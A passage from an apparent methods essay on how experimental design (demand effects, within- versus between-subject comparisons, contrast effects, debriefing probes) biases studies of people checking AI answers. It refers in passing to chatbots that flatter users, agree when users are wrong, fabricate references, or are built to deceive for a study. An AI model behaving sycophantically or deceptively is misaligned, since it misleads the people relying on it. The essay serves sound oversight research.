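Even if participants guess correctly and oblige, the measured effect need not be inflated. De Quidt and colleagues break it down in a way that, for the warning experiment, gives

measured effect = true effect + demand when warned − demand when unwarned

where "demand" is the change in detection caused by wanting to fit the researchers' aims. Suppose that the true effect is 15 points. If participants catch 5 points more errors under the banner to oblige, and let 5 points more slip by without it, the measured effect is 25 points. If they try equally hard to impress in both conditions, it is still 15. Random assignment cannot prevent the bias, because the treatment itself creates the difference in demand.

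Zizzo concludes that demand effects are usually a problem only when they push results in the direction the researchers predicted. So if participants in a within-subject study could easily guess the hypothesis and a warning still had no effect, the study is fairly good evidence that the warning doesn't work. A positive result from the same study would be harder to interpret.

### The dispute over auditors

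Accounting researchers argued about these claims in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly because of experiments on *auditor independence*, an auditor's freedom from the influence of the company whose accounts it checks. Audit firms also sold consulting, known as management advisory services, to the companies they audited, and critics feared that this income would make them lenient. Experimenters varied the level of consulting to see whether people's view of the auditor changed, and often showed each participant several levels.

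Kurt Pany and Philip Reckers argued in 1987 that these within-subject results were suspect because demand characteristics were driving them. Gul and Lian (1994) retested the claim in *The Effects of Demand Characteristics in Auditor Independence Studies* and reported that Pany and Reckers had found such effects when the same people responded to four levels of consulting.

Harsha and Knapp (1990), in *The Use of Within- and Between-Subjects Experimental Designs in Behavioral Accounting Research*, accepted that researchers can produce demand effects by using sufficiently "transparent" materials, but denied that this discredits earlier, well-structured within-subject studies. Evidence that participants act as they think the researcher expects when a manipulation is obvious doesn't establish that they did so when it was less obvious.

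They also objected to comparing the two designs by statistical significance alone, and asked researchers to compare the strength of the effects too. In the earlier warning example, suppose two studies of 34 people each measure an effect of exactly 15 points, scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5. The within-subject study gives t = 2.9 (p ≈ 0.006), and the between-subject study gives t = 1.5 (p ≈ 0.15). A reader who looked only at significance would think the effect had disappeared in the between-subject study and might blame demand effects, although the two estimates are identical.

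It is safer to compare the strength of effects across the two designs in percentage points than in standardised measures. Some standardised measures for within-subject studies divide the effect by the standard deviation of each person's difference between conditions, which shrinks as the correlation between scores in the two conditions rises. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points in each condition and the correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the differences is 19 points. A 15-point effect would then be 0.79 standard deviations in the within-subject study and 0.5 in the between-subject one.

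Schepanski, Tubbs and Grimlund (1992), in *Issues of concern regarding within- and between-subjects designs in behavioral accounting research*, wrote that researchers should not use results from either design as the standard of validity for the other. A within-subject result is therefore not necessarily wrong if a between-subject study fails to reproduce it. Every method has flaws, so only evidence from different methods can reduce the uncertainty about a finding. If the two designs disagree in a warning study, the disagreement needs to be explained, and demand effects are only one possible explanation.

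Gul and Lian ran both designs in experiments with 208 students, varying the consulting and the client's financial condition over two levels each. The client's financial condition had a significant effect in both designs, but consulting had one only in the within-subject design. Gul and Lian concluded that demand effects caused the consulting result, and that the risk of demand effects depends on the issue as well as the design.

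That is plausible, because people can easily guess the approved view on the ethics of consulting for an audit client. But Harsha and Knapp's objection applies here too. If consulting had a weaker effect than finances, it would lose significance first in the less powerful design, even without demand effects. People may also need to see two amounts of consulting before they can tell whether either is large, which would be a contrast effect.

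Auditors resemble AI overseers more closely than most participants in psychology experiments do. They check other people's work, which is mostly sound, and are trained to look for misstatements. Few are available for research, which makes within-subject designs attractive. But because their job is to spot what doesn't fit, auditors may be quick to notice which detail of a case keeps changing, and they know their profession's official view. A radiologist or security engineer who reviews AI output likewise knows that a good reviewer is supposed to be sceptical. However, professionals also care about being right and may be less willing to change their judgment to please a researcher. Gul and Lian's participants were students, so their study cannot show which tendency is stronger in professionals.

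### Measuring demand by creating more of it

The accounting researchers inferred demand from differences between designs, but De Quidt and colleagues measured it directly by deliberately adding some. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks from economics. In each task, some participants read a sentence that encouraged more of a behaviour, such as giving, investing or working, and others read one that encouraged less of it. The *weak* version said that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. The *strong* version asked outright, beginning "You will do us a favor if you".

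If the hidden cues in an ordinary experiment are no stronger than these open ones, then people's behaviour without any demand lies somewhere between the averages of the two groups. The same reasoning puts limits on a treatment effect:

lower bound = treated group asked for less − control group asked for more

upper bound = treated group asked for more − control group asked for less

In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair of presses. Some earned nothing extra for their score, while others earned a cent per 100 points. These are the average scores with the strong requests, converted from the paper's 0-to-1 scale.

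| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 1,364 | 1,904 |
| Asked to work harder | 1,620 | 1,968 |
| Asked to work less hard | 1,020 | 1,796 |

When participants received no request, the bonus raised the score by 540 points. The lower bound on its effect is 1,796 − 1,620 = 176 points and the upper bound is 1,968 − 1,020 = 948. If hidden demand in the original experiment was as strong as a plea for a favour, the bonus might account for only a third of the measured effect. It would still have some effect, since the lower bound is reliably above zero.

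The weak requests give much tighter bounds, of 530 and 588 points. Participants without a bonus scored slightly lower when the researchers expected hard work than when they expected the opposite, probably by chance, so de Quidt and colleagues used the average of the two groups to calculate the bounds.

Researchers who want a single estimate can instead make the same request of both groups, so that everyone has the same idea of what the researchers want. The bonus added 348 points among people asked to work harder and 776 among people asked to work less hard. The two estimates differ because people without a bonus responded far more to the requests. Their midpoint is 562, close to the original estimate of 540.

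Across the 11 tasks, the average gap between the group asked for more and the group asked for less was 0.13 standard deviations with the weak wording and 0.6 with the strong wording. The two wordings changed people's answers about the hypothesis by similar amounts. This suggests that learning what researchers expect has a small effect on behaviour and that a personal request adds much more, although the strong wording may also have made people surer of their guess.

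An oversight team could use the method by telling some participants that it expects them to flag more answers than they normally would, and others that it expects them to flag fewer. This raises two difficulties that mostly don't arise in the economic tasks.

Telling participants that the researchers expect many flags also gives them information about the AI. They may reasonably conclude that its answers contain many errors, and flag more in order to be accurate. The bounds would probably still contain the true value, since this information pushes behaviour in the same direction as the demand, but they would be wider than necessary. Telling everyone the error rate beforehand would largely solve this.

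The other difficulty is that the bounds are valid only if the open request is at least as informative as the hidden cues. De Quidt and colleagues think that the weak wording meets this condition in typical studies. The weak wording may not meet it in a within-subject study where participants see a banner appear and then vanish, because that change conveys the hypothesis about as clearly as a sentence would. The strong wording is safer there, though it gives wider bounds.

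Measuring weak demand also takes a large sample. A between-subject comparison needs about 1,860 people to detect a gap of 0.13 standard deviations with 80% power, many more than most oversight experiments recruit. De Quidt and colleagues suggest a design that needs fewer people, in which participants repeat a task at the end of the study with a request added. In their data, this gave about the same gaps as using separate groups.

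### Trying to manufacture a result

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether demand effects can change a study's conclusion by repeating five published political science experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one experiment, people read a news article about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, and some versions stressed the group's right to free speech. Mummolo and Peterson told randomly chosen respondents about the purpose of the experiment. Depending on the survey, they gave a hint, stated the hypothesis outright, or told different groups to expect opposite results. On average, this information did not change the treatment effects. Even when they also offered some respondents money to answer as the researchers expected, the effects changed only in some cases and not on average.

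The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) objects that Mummolo and Peterson's participants may not have been reading. This matters for oversight because a trained reviewer would presumably read the instructions. In de Quidt and colleagues' panel, which was representative of the US population, about 65% of people failed a test of whether they were reading carefully, and those who passed responded significantly more to the demand sentences. Results from distracted participants could therefore understate the demand effects among careful ones. But inattention can't fully explain weak responses. Only 10% of workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, failed the same test, and MTurk workers still responded only modestly to the weak wording.

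In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) considered an unscrupulous experimenter who uses demand to hide a real effect or create a false one. They recruited 236 students from a university laboratory pool, 756 people on MTurk and 732 on Prolific, another online recruitment platform. Participants made pairs of decisions that usually show four well-known results. One group received no request, while the other two were strongly urged to choose either higher or lower amounts throughout. The team then compared the first decision of a pair from one group with the second decision from another, choosing the groups to weaken the known result as much as possible.

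All three directional results persisted. For example, a promise to match donations to a food bank normally raised the amount the charity received from students by $8.62. The difference was still $6.20 when the team compared matched donations from people asked to give less with unmatched donations from people asked to give more. Students also paid too much for a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning and too little for one with a 90% chance, and opposing requests barely altered this pattern.

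The fourth result was expected to be null, because earlier research had found that people are no more impatient about money when the sooner payment comes today than when it comes tomorrow. Opposing requests did not create a significant difference among the students, but they did in both online samples. The shifts were small, between 0.08 and 0.15 standard deviations for each direction of request, but the larger samples made them detectable.

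Much of this evidence is reassuring. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the potential impact of demand is limited and that good design normally deals with it. Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston went further and largely dismissed the worry even for within-subject surveys, but *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that they relied on six experiments with convenience samples.

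There are still reasons to be cautious about within-subject oversight studies. Mummolo and Peterson's respondents knew the hypothesis but saw only one version of the material, so they had to guess how they would have answered a different one. Winichakul and colleagues' participants saw both decisions in a pair, but each participant got the same request for both. A participant in a within-subject study who works out that it is about a banner can exaggerate a difference more easily than the people in either of those studies, because they can remember how they behaved without the banner and do more when it appears.

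The effects in oversight research are also often small. Ibrahim and colleagues' plain sycophancy warning, for example, lowered trust by 0.18 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11. Suppose that weak demand sentences would open a gap of 0.13 standard deviations in both the warned and the unwarned group, with people's ordinary ratings in the middle. The bounds would then extend 0.13 on either side of each estimate, from 0.05 to 0.31 for trust and from −0.02 to 0.24 for objectivity. The 0.13 comes from economic games, and Mummolo and Peterson's results suggest that survey answers may move less. But demand that would hardly matter to a charity measuring the benefit of matched donations could account for a good part of a warning's effect on ratings.

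### Being asked to check the AI

Most oversight experiments instruct participants to check the AI's answers, which is a plainer cue to what is being tested than any banner. When a researcher asks people to look for errors, they expect the text to contain some. Participants in both designs therefore start out more alert than someone using a chatbot to get something done.

This general alertness differs from demand that favours one condition. Its effect cancels out of the comparison if it raises detection equally with and without the warning, but the increases may differ. The table uses the detection rates from the carryover example, which are assumed here to describe ordinary use, where nobody has asked people to check anything.

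| | Unwarned | Warned | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Instruction adds 10 points in both conditions | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Instruction already has the same effect as the warning | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

If the instruction adds 10 points in both conditions, the experiment overstates how many errors people catch but measures the warning's effect correctly. If the instruction has already made everyone as careful as the warning would, the warning appears useless, even though it would help ordinary users. Switching to a between-subject design solves neither problem, because both groups read the same instruction.

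Alertness can therefore hide the effect of a warning, while a correct guess about the hypothesis exaggerates it, and a within-subject study may contain both. Asking participants to check an AI's answers also makes null results harder to interpret. Peters and Scharlau found that telling people to stay sceptical made almost no difference. The instruction may not have worked, or judging an AI's advice may already have made participants sceptical without it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the task as well. For example, they could ask some people to check a chatbot's answers and others to use the same answers to write a report, then count the errors each group corrects.

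Whether alertness counts as a bias depends on whom the experiment is supposed to represent. De Quidt and colleagues note that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority. Part of the ordinary response to a bonus, for instance, may be a response to what the employer seems to want. Similarly, a bank that employs people to check AI-drafted letters has told them to look for mistakes, so an experiment that gives the same instruction reproduces a real feature of their situation, but not that of someone who asks a chatbot about a rash. Even for the bank's staff, the match is imperfect if they meet one error a week and the experiment puts errors in half of the outputs, as Puppart and Aru's did.

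### Ratings, flags and paid accuracy

Demand should have the most influence where participants lose least by going along with it. Ratings of trust or objectivity are an obvious case, because nobody can show that a 4 out of 7 should have been a 5, and the participant loses nothing by changing the rating. Demand could explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' warning lowered ratings of the chatbot but had no reliable effect on how people saw their own conflicts, since the warning was about the chatbot. A real change of opinion that was too weak to affect anything else could also explain this.

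A participant who wants the warning to succeed can easily flag more answers but can't decide to become better at recognising errors. Trying to please should therefore lower the criterion for flagging but leave sensitivity (d′) roughly unchanged. The warned checker in the opening numerical example showed this pattern, but a reader can't tell from false alarms and d′ whether the checker was trying to please or had become genuinely more cautious.

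Demand effects can also change sensitivity, because people can please a researcher by working harder, as the key-pressers without a bonus did. A participant who reads every answer twice when the banner is shown, and skims when it isn't, may have a higher d′ with the banner for reasons that would not apply outside the study.

Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to ignore what they think the researchers want, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In the key-pressing task, the strong requests produced a gap of 0.78 standard deviations among people without a bonus and 0.23 among people with one. But in the tasks where de Quidt and colleagues compared real with hypothetical money, people responded to the requests about equally under both. They suggest that the stakes, about a dollar, may have been too low, or that real payment may have made people keener to return the favour. Almog's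 participants could earn a $5 bonus that depended only on accuracy, yet they still turned down good advice when they knew a researcher would review how much they had used the AI. By his estimate, they replaced recommendations that were right 85% of the time with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time.

The payment rule also has to penalize false alarms. The warned checker in the opening example made eleven fewer correct judgments than the unwarned one, so at ten cents per correct judgment, the extra flagging would cost that checker $1.10. A rule that pays only for errors caught would reward people for flagging everything, which is also the easiest way to please a researcher who seems to want a high detection rate.

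## Contrast effects: judging AI outputs together or one at a time

A *contrast effect* is a shift in the judgment of one thing caused by comparing it with another thing seen in the study. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he was right to stop speaking to his sister. A participant may find the reply kind and sensible when reading it alone, but one-sided next to a reply that asks how the sister sees the quarrel. Hiding the hypothesis can reduce demand effects, but it wouldn't remove a contrast effect, because participants give their honest opinion both times.

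Psychologists study contrast by varying the *evaluation mode*, which is whether people judge options side by side (*joint evaluation*) or judge one option alone (*separate evaluation*). *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people favoured one option in joint evaluation and the other in separate evaluation.

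### The two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were looking for a second-hand music dictionary and planned to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. A third of the questionnaires described both dictionaries and asked for a price for each, while the rest described only one. The online essay collection Read the Sequences gives the average prices.

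| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

Students who saw both dictionaries offered $8 more for the larger, damaged one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller, undamaged dictionary offered $4 more. That $4 gap could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the $12 change in the gap between joint and separate evaluation is very unlikely to be (p < 0.001).

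Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. A hard-to-evaluate attribute therefore has little influence when people judge an option alone, and more when they can compare that option with another.

If this is right, telling people what counts as a good value for an attribute should make the reversal disappear. Hsee tested this with 202 students, who said what they would pay for a CD changer. One model held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs with a rating of 0.01%. Every student learned that lower distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most models on the market fell between 0.002% and 0.012%.

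| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, they offered more for the better-sounding model in both modes. Most of the change came from students who saw a single model. A demand effect is unlikely to explain the change, since these students didn't know what the other model was like.

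Hsee and colleagues also had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 on the strength of an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one of four scores. Students who knew nothing about the exam gave an average of 5.1 to a score of 1,100 and 5.8 to a score of 1,400, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who knew that the average score was 1,250, ratings rose from 4.7 for a score of 1,200 to 6.4 for 1,300, but hardly differed between 1,100 and 1,200 or between 1,300 and 1,400. When students knew the best and worst possible scores, ratings rose from 3.0 to 8.3 across the same range. People can therefore make fine distinctions in a between-subject design if they know the scale, and seeing a second option is just one way to learn it.

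### Range effects and private scales

In the 1970s, the psychologist E. C. Poulton warned that a person's response to one treatment can depend on the range of other treatments they have met, which he called a *range effect*. He concluded that researchers should ordinarily avoid within-subject designs or back them up with between-subject results. Greenwald accepted that range effects occur but noted Poulton's admission that giving each person a single stimulus doesn't always prevent them. The person's response may still depend on the range of stimuli they have met outside the laboratory.

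Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described a kind of sensitisation in which people give an attribute more weight because it changes from trial to trial. A participant who sees confidence scores of 60%, 75% and 90% on successive AI answers will probably take them into account, whereas someone who sees 75% every time may soon ignore the number. The first participant may also guess the hypothesis, but doesn't need to guess it to give the scores more weight.

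Separate groups have the opposite problem, because each group may use a different scale. In 1999, Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). One group rated the number 9 and another rated 221, and the average rating for 9 was higher. Birnbaum suggested that people compared 9 with other single-digit numbers, where it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, where it is small. If so, ratings from separate groups can rank items in an order that no participant would accept.

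Birnbaum's example is a poor one because its result depends on the rating scale. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated it with 444 online workers and got the same result on the original 1-to-10 scale, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. But 55% of the people rating the number 9 gave it exactly 9, so many had apparently confused the rating scale with the numbers they were supposed to compare 9 with. On a slider without numbers, 221 was rated higher than 9, with averages of 3.79 and 2.61 (converted to the 1-to-10 scale). It was also rated higher on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

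Separate ratings can still mislead. Using the slider, Leong and colleagues found that separate groups rated 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94) and −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). Presumably, the zeros made people think of three-digit numbers and the minus sign made them think of negative ones. But separate groups correctly rated the much larger 221 above 9 once the confusing scale was removed, so separate ratings are most likely to mislead when the real difference is small or when something about the item suggests its own standard of comparison.

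A simple model shows how both designs can go wrong. Suppose people rate how sycophantic a reply is by where it falls between the least and most sycophantic replies they have in mind:

rating = 10 × (reply − least) / (most − least)

Suppose chatbot A's replies are spread evenly between 50 and 70 on an underlying measure from 0 to 100, and chatbot B's between 70 and 90. Their average ratings depend on what people compare the replies with.

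| Replies people have in mind | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from 0 to 100 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Only those of the chatbot they are rating | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Those of both chatbots | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

The first row describes someone with wide experience of chatbots, who sees a 2-point difference. With inexperienced people, a between-subject experiment would find no difference (second row), and a within-subject experiment would find a 5-point difference (third row). Real participants have all encountered flattery before, so their ratings would be less extreme than those in the last two rows.

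The problem of private scales mainly affects ratings. If one group catches 55% of seeded errors and another catches 40%, the percentages are comparable even if the groups have different ideas of what a bad answer looks like. But contrast can still change the percentages. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated subtle and glaring fabrications in the same session, and the glaring ones may have made the subtle ones look more accurate. This wouldn't by itself bias the comparison between people with and without a warning, since both groups saw the same mixture, but participants might have detected a different share of the subtle fabrications if they had seen no glaring ones.

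### Flaws visible alone and flaws visible by comparison

Hsee and colleagues point out that yes-or-no attributes are usually easy to evaluate alone. A shopper who sees a broken vase doesn't need an intact one to know that breakage is bad. Some faults in AI outputs are like this. Anyone can check whether a program passes its tests by running them, or whether a sum is right by working it out again, so seeing a second output would add little.

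Other faults are a matter of degree or omission. The man who quarrelled with his sister can see that the chatbot agrees with him, but not how much a fair adviser would have agreed. Every sentence in a slanted summary of a political dispute may be true, and the reader can't see which facts the chatbot left out. An answer that omits a necessary caveat about a medicine looks the same as an answer about a medicine that needs none. A second answer can reveal any of these faults immediately.

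The dictionary experiment suggests that seeing answers together or separately might change which of these two kinds of fault matters more. For example, a long answer might list all the side effects of a drug but contain a spelling mistake, while a short, clean answer lists only half of them. People who read only one answer may rate the short one higher, because a spelling mistake is easier to judge than completeness. People who read both can see what the short answer leaves out.

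An answer can also look complete because its scope is narrow. Hsee (1998) compared 7 ounces of ice cream in a 5-ounce cup with 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. People who saw only one serving valued the smaller, overflowing one more, while those who saw both preferred the larger one. Similarly, people who see only one chatbot answer might rate it more highly if it fully answers a narrow version of the question.

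Whether people can see a flaw without a comparison also depends on what they know. Hsee and colleagues give the example of the GMAT, a business school admissions test whose scores are hard to interpret without knowing how applicants usually do. A pharmacist may notice a missing warning about drug interactions without seeing a second answer, while a patient may not. Whether outputs are judged together or one at a time should therefore matter less in studies of experts working in their own field.

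The analogy with shopping is weak because Hsee and colleagues assume that people know which direction is better, such as more entries or less distortion, and users of a sycophantic chatbot may not. Someone who sees a flattering reply next to a critical one will notice the difference but may decide that the critical reply is unfair. Joint evaluation would then make agreement count for more in the judgment and make the judgment worse. So an experimenter can't assume that a participant who notices more agreement in one reply has recognised it as a fault.

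Side-by-side tests also produce higher scores for a purely statistical reason. Take a checker with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.36, as in the opening numerical example, and suppose that half the answers are wrong. If the checker judges one answer at a time and sets the threshold at the midpoint, the chance of a correct judgment is

Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.68) = 75%

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Now suppose the checker sees one wrong answer and one right answer together and has to pick the wrong one. The best strategy is to pick whichever feels more wrong. The difference between the two feelings has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two feelings add. The chance of a correct choice is

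Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.96) = 83%

The checker's impression of each answer is the same in both tests. The extra 8 points come from having two impressions to compare and knowing that exactly one answer is wrong. Only a score above 83% would suggest that seeing the answers together made the fault easier to recognise. A person using one chatbot at home has no second answer to compare and doesn't know in advance whether the answer is wrong.

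### Side by side, in sequence and across tasks

Joint and separate evaluation are the ends of a continuum. Hsee and colleagues note that someone who judges several options at different times may remember an earlier one and compare the current one with it. Strictly speaking, evaluation is separate only if each person sees a single option.

Participants can compare two answers to the same question most easily when both are on the screen, because they can check them line by line. Comparison is harder when the second answer replaces the first, because participants have to rely on memory. Their judgment of the first answer also can't be affected by the second, which they haven't seen yet. Comparison is hardest when the two answers are about different topics. Participants may still notice that one chatbot gives more praise than another, even if one reply is about a quarrel and the other about a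 business plan. But reading a careful caveat in an answer about diabetes won't help them notice that an answer about mortgages is missing one.

Most within-subject oversight experiments use new items in each condition, because participants who saw the same items again would already know where the errors were. The contrast in these experiments is therefore likely to be smaller than the dictionary reversal suggests, especially for omissions.

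People can fail to compare options even when they judge them one after another. In a 1992 experiment by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White, which Hsee and colleagues describe, participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements side by side, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When participants rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. To produce that percentage, each person must have rated both settlements, so seeing both was not enough to make people judge them as they did side by side. However, the switch from choosing to rating could explain part of the reversal.

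Studies of AI systems sometimes let people use one system and then another for the same task. *StorySage* (2025) describes a test of an AI system that helps people write their autobiographies. Participants in the control group used a simpler baseline system, evaluated it and then tried StorySage. The paper suggests that the baseline gave them a more concrete basis for judging StorySage's delays, but acknowledges that fatigue or a bias in favour of the second system may also have influenced their ratings. Eight of these participants preferred StorySage, three preferred the baseline and two had no preference. Because everyone in this group used the baseline first, their ratings can't separate a contrast effect from fatigue or practice.

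Contrast can be useful. Greenwald observes that psychologists studying how well people tell brightnesses apart present them close together because they want to find the limits of perception. Similarly, a side-by-side test of AI answers shows which faults people can recognise under favourable conditions. Such a test would also be realistic for someone who routinely puts the same question to two chatbots, but not for most users, who rely on one.

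### Evaluation mode in studies of AI advice and AI answers

Direct evidence about how evaluation mode affects human oversight of AI is thin. The most relevant experiment concerns translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in news translations, nearly all of them by machines. Eight people worked on translations from Chinese to English and ten on translations from English to German. They marked the same translations one at a time and in pairs. (One of the eight marked errors so differently from the others that the analysis left that person out.)

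Different systems often make the same error, so Song and colleagues measured how consistently each translator marked a shared error in both translations.

| | One at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, translations shown together | 27% | 68% |
| Chinese to English, translations never shown together | 27% | 47% |
| English to German, translations shown together | 45% | 79% |
| English to German, translations never shown together | 46% | 64% |

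The translators also agreed more about which translation was better when they evaluated translations in pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German. Song and colleagues report that evaluating translations in pairs revealed subtle errors that translators had overlooked when evaluating them one at a time.

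The experiment had no answer key, so greater consistency may not mean greater accuracy. Someone who marks a phrase in the left-hand translation can repeat the mark on the right, even if the phrase is correct. Such copying doesn't as easily explain the increase in consistency for translations that never appeared together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations may have sharpened the translators' standards, which would be a form of carryover. Familiarity with the texts could also explain the increase, if the translators had seen them before judging translations in pairs. Even these professionals were inconsistent when they saw one translation at a time.

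An experiment on *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to accept advice from algorithms, had a different result. Some earlier studies that found aversion had asked people to choose between sources of advice. Logg et al. (2019) suspected that this direct comparison might explain why their own between-subject experiments had found the opposite. They asked 154 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph. One group then got advice they believed came from an algorithm, and a second group got advice they believed came from another participant. On average, people moved 50% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 35% of the way towards the other participant's. A third group chose which adviser to hear from, and 39 of its 52 members (75%) chose the algorithm. People therefore favoured the algorithm both when they compared the advisers directly and when they had only one.

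This is only weak evidence that evaluation mode doesn't matter in oversight. People in the third group compared two labels before seeing any advice, so they had no chance to notice a fault in one answer by reading the other. Hsee's theory predicts a reversal only when one option is better on an attribute that is hard to evaluate and the other is better on one that is easy to evaluate, but the advisers differed in only one respect. Logg et al. also measured reliance on advice in two groups and choice of adviser in the third, so they can compare the direction of the preference across modes but not its strength.

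*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) also found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. That result concerns bias towards a source rather than the ability to spot a bad answer.

Joint evaluation can also draw attention to differences that have nothing to do with quality. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested AI models that judge recorded speech. One model gave a clip almost the same score with or without a second of silence at each end. But when it compared the two versions directly, it preferred the padded one only about 7% of the time. Other models showed mixed results or many ties, and results from AI judges aren't a reliable guide to how people would judge.

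Something similar may happen with human judges. On compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture, visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote on the answers, which appear side by side. In an experiment on the site, *Worth the Wait?* (2026), some answers appeared gradually, while others were stored and appeared all at once. Appearing all at once lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points, although how an answer appears has no bearing on whether it is correct. Every visitor saw two answers, so we can't tell from the votes whether someone reading a single answer would have cared how it appeared.

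## Awareness probes: asking participants what they noticed

Votes, flags and ratings record what participants chose, but not what they noticed, so researchers ask them about that, usually at the end of the study. These questions are called *awareness probes*. A single questionnaire often mixes up two things that participants might be aware of.

*Hypothesis awareness* means knowing or guessing what the researchers are testing. It threatens a study's validity because it can cause demand effects. *Awareness of the AI's behaviour* means noticing what the AI did, for example that it agreed with everything or invented a reference. In oversight research, this is often what researchers want to measure.

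Noticing a chatbot's flattery is easy to confuse with guessing that the study is about flattery, because the flattery is the best clue to the study's purpose. Suppose a participant writes, "I think you were testing whether the chatbot says yes to everything." A psychologist looking for people who saw through the study would mark this participant as a problem, while an oversight researcher should count the same answer as a success. It is also a problem if the participant argued with the chatbot because they thought the researchers wanted them to, but not if they carried on as they would at home. The team therefore has to ask participants what the AI did and, separately, what they thought the researchers expected.

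People can also be aware of some parts of an AI's influence and not others. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review of claims that people decide things without knowing why, Newell and Shanks distinguish between being unaware of a cue, of what it predicts, and of how one uses it. For example, one user may not notice that a chatbot keeps agreeing with them. Another may notice but take the agreement as a sign that they are right. A third may know that agreement proves little and still not realise how much it swayed them.

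*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) asked participants about both a language model's bias and its influence on them. A thousand people wrote with the help of a model that favoured one side of an issue, then said whether its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" and whether it had "inspired or changed" their argument. Only 34% of those who shared the model's opinion, and about 20% of those who didn't, thought it had affected their argument. But each question combines two claims, because a person can find one-sided suggestions reasonable, and an assistant can inspire an argument without changing it. Some people who denied any influence may also have been right, since a model can shift the average opinion without shifting everyone's.

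### From open questions to pointed ones

In *funnel debriefing*, researchers start with open questions and gradually ask more specific ones. This method would suit a study of whether a warning banner helps people notice sycophancy.

| Step | About the study | About the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | What do you think this study was about? | How would you describe the assistant to a friend? |
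| Anything unusual | Did anything about the study seem odd? | Did anything about the assistant strike you? |
| Pointed question | Did you think we expected the banner to change what you did? If so, did you act differently because of that? | Did the assistant ever agree with you when you were wrong? |
| Recognition | Which of these four questions do you think we were testing? | Which of these six replies did the assistant give you? |

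Each question needs its own page, and participants shouldn't be able to go back, because a pointed question reveals the purpose of the earlier ones. For the same reason, the team should ask the open questions in both columns before the pointed questions in either. Scorers should follow written rules and not know each participant's condition.

In the recognition questions at the end of the funnel, participants choose from a set of options. These questions pick up impressions that participants can't put into words, but participants can also answer them correctly by guessing. The six replies should therefore include some that the participant never received.

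A *suspicion probe* asks whether participants thought the researchers were misleading them. An oversight experiment needs one if it uses a cover story, such as describing a deliberately deceptive model as an ordinary assistant. A suitable wording is "Did you at any point doubt what we told you about the assistant?"

Psychologists have used such probes for decades without establishing that they work. *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes*, by Barrett, Neuberg and Luce, examined 1,130 studies from a leading social psychology journal. Three quarters of the studies involved deception, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, but only 12% of all the studies reported using a suspicion probe. Of those, 30% mentioned scoring the answers, often without explaining how.

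*The Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis Scale* (Rubin, 2016) describes a quicker instrument with four items. Participants rate their agreement with statements such as "I knew what the researchers were investigating in this research", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Rubin reports that the scale has good internal reliability, meaning that people answer the four items consistently. In published research that used the scale, participants tended not to be very aware of the hypothesis. Rubin suggests that low scores can help rebut the claim that demand effects produced a result.

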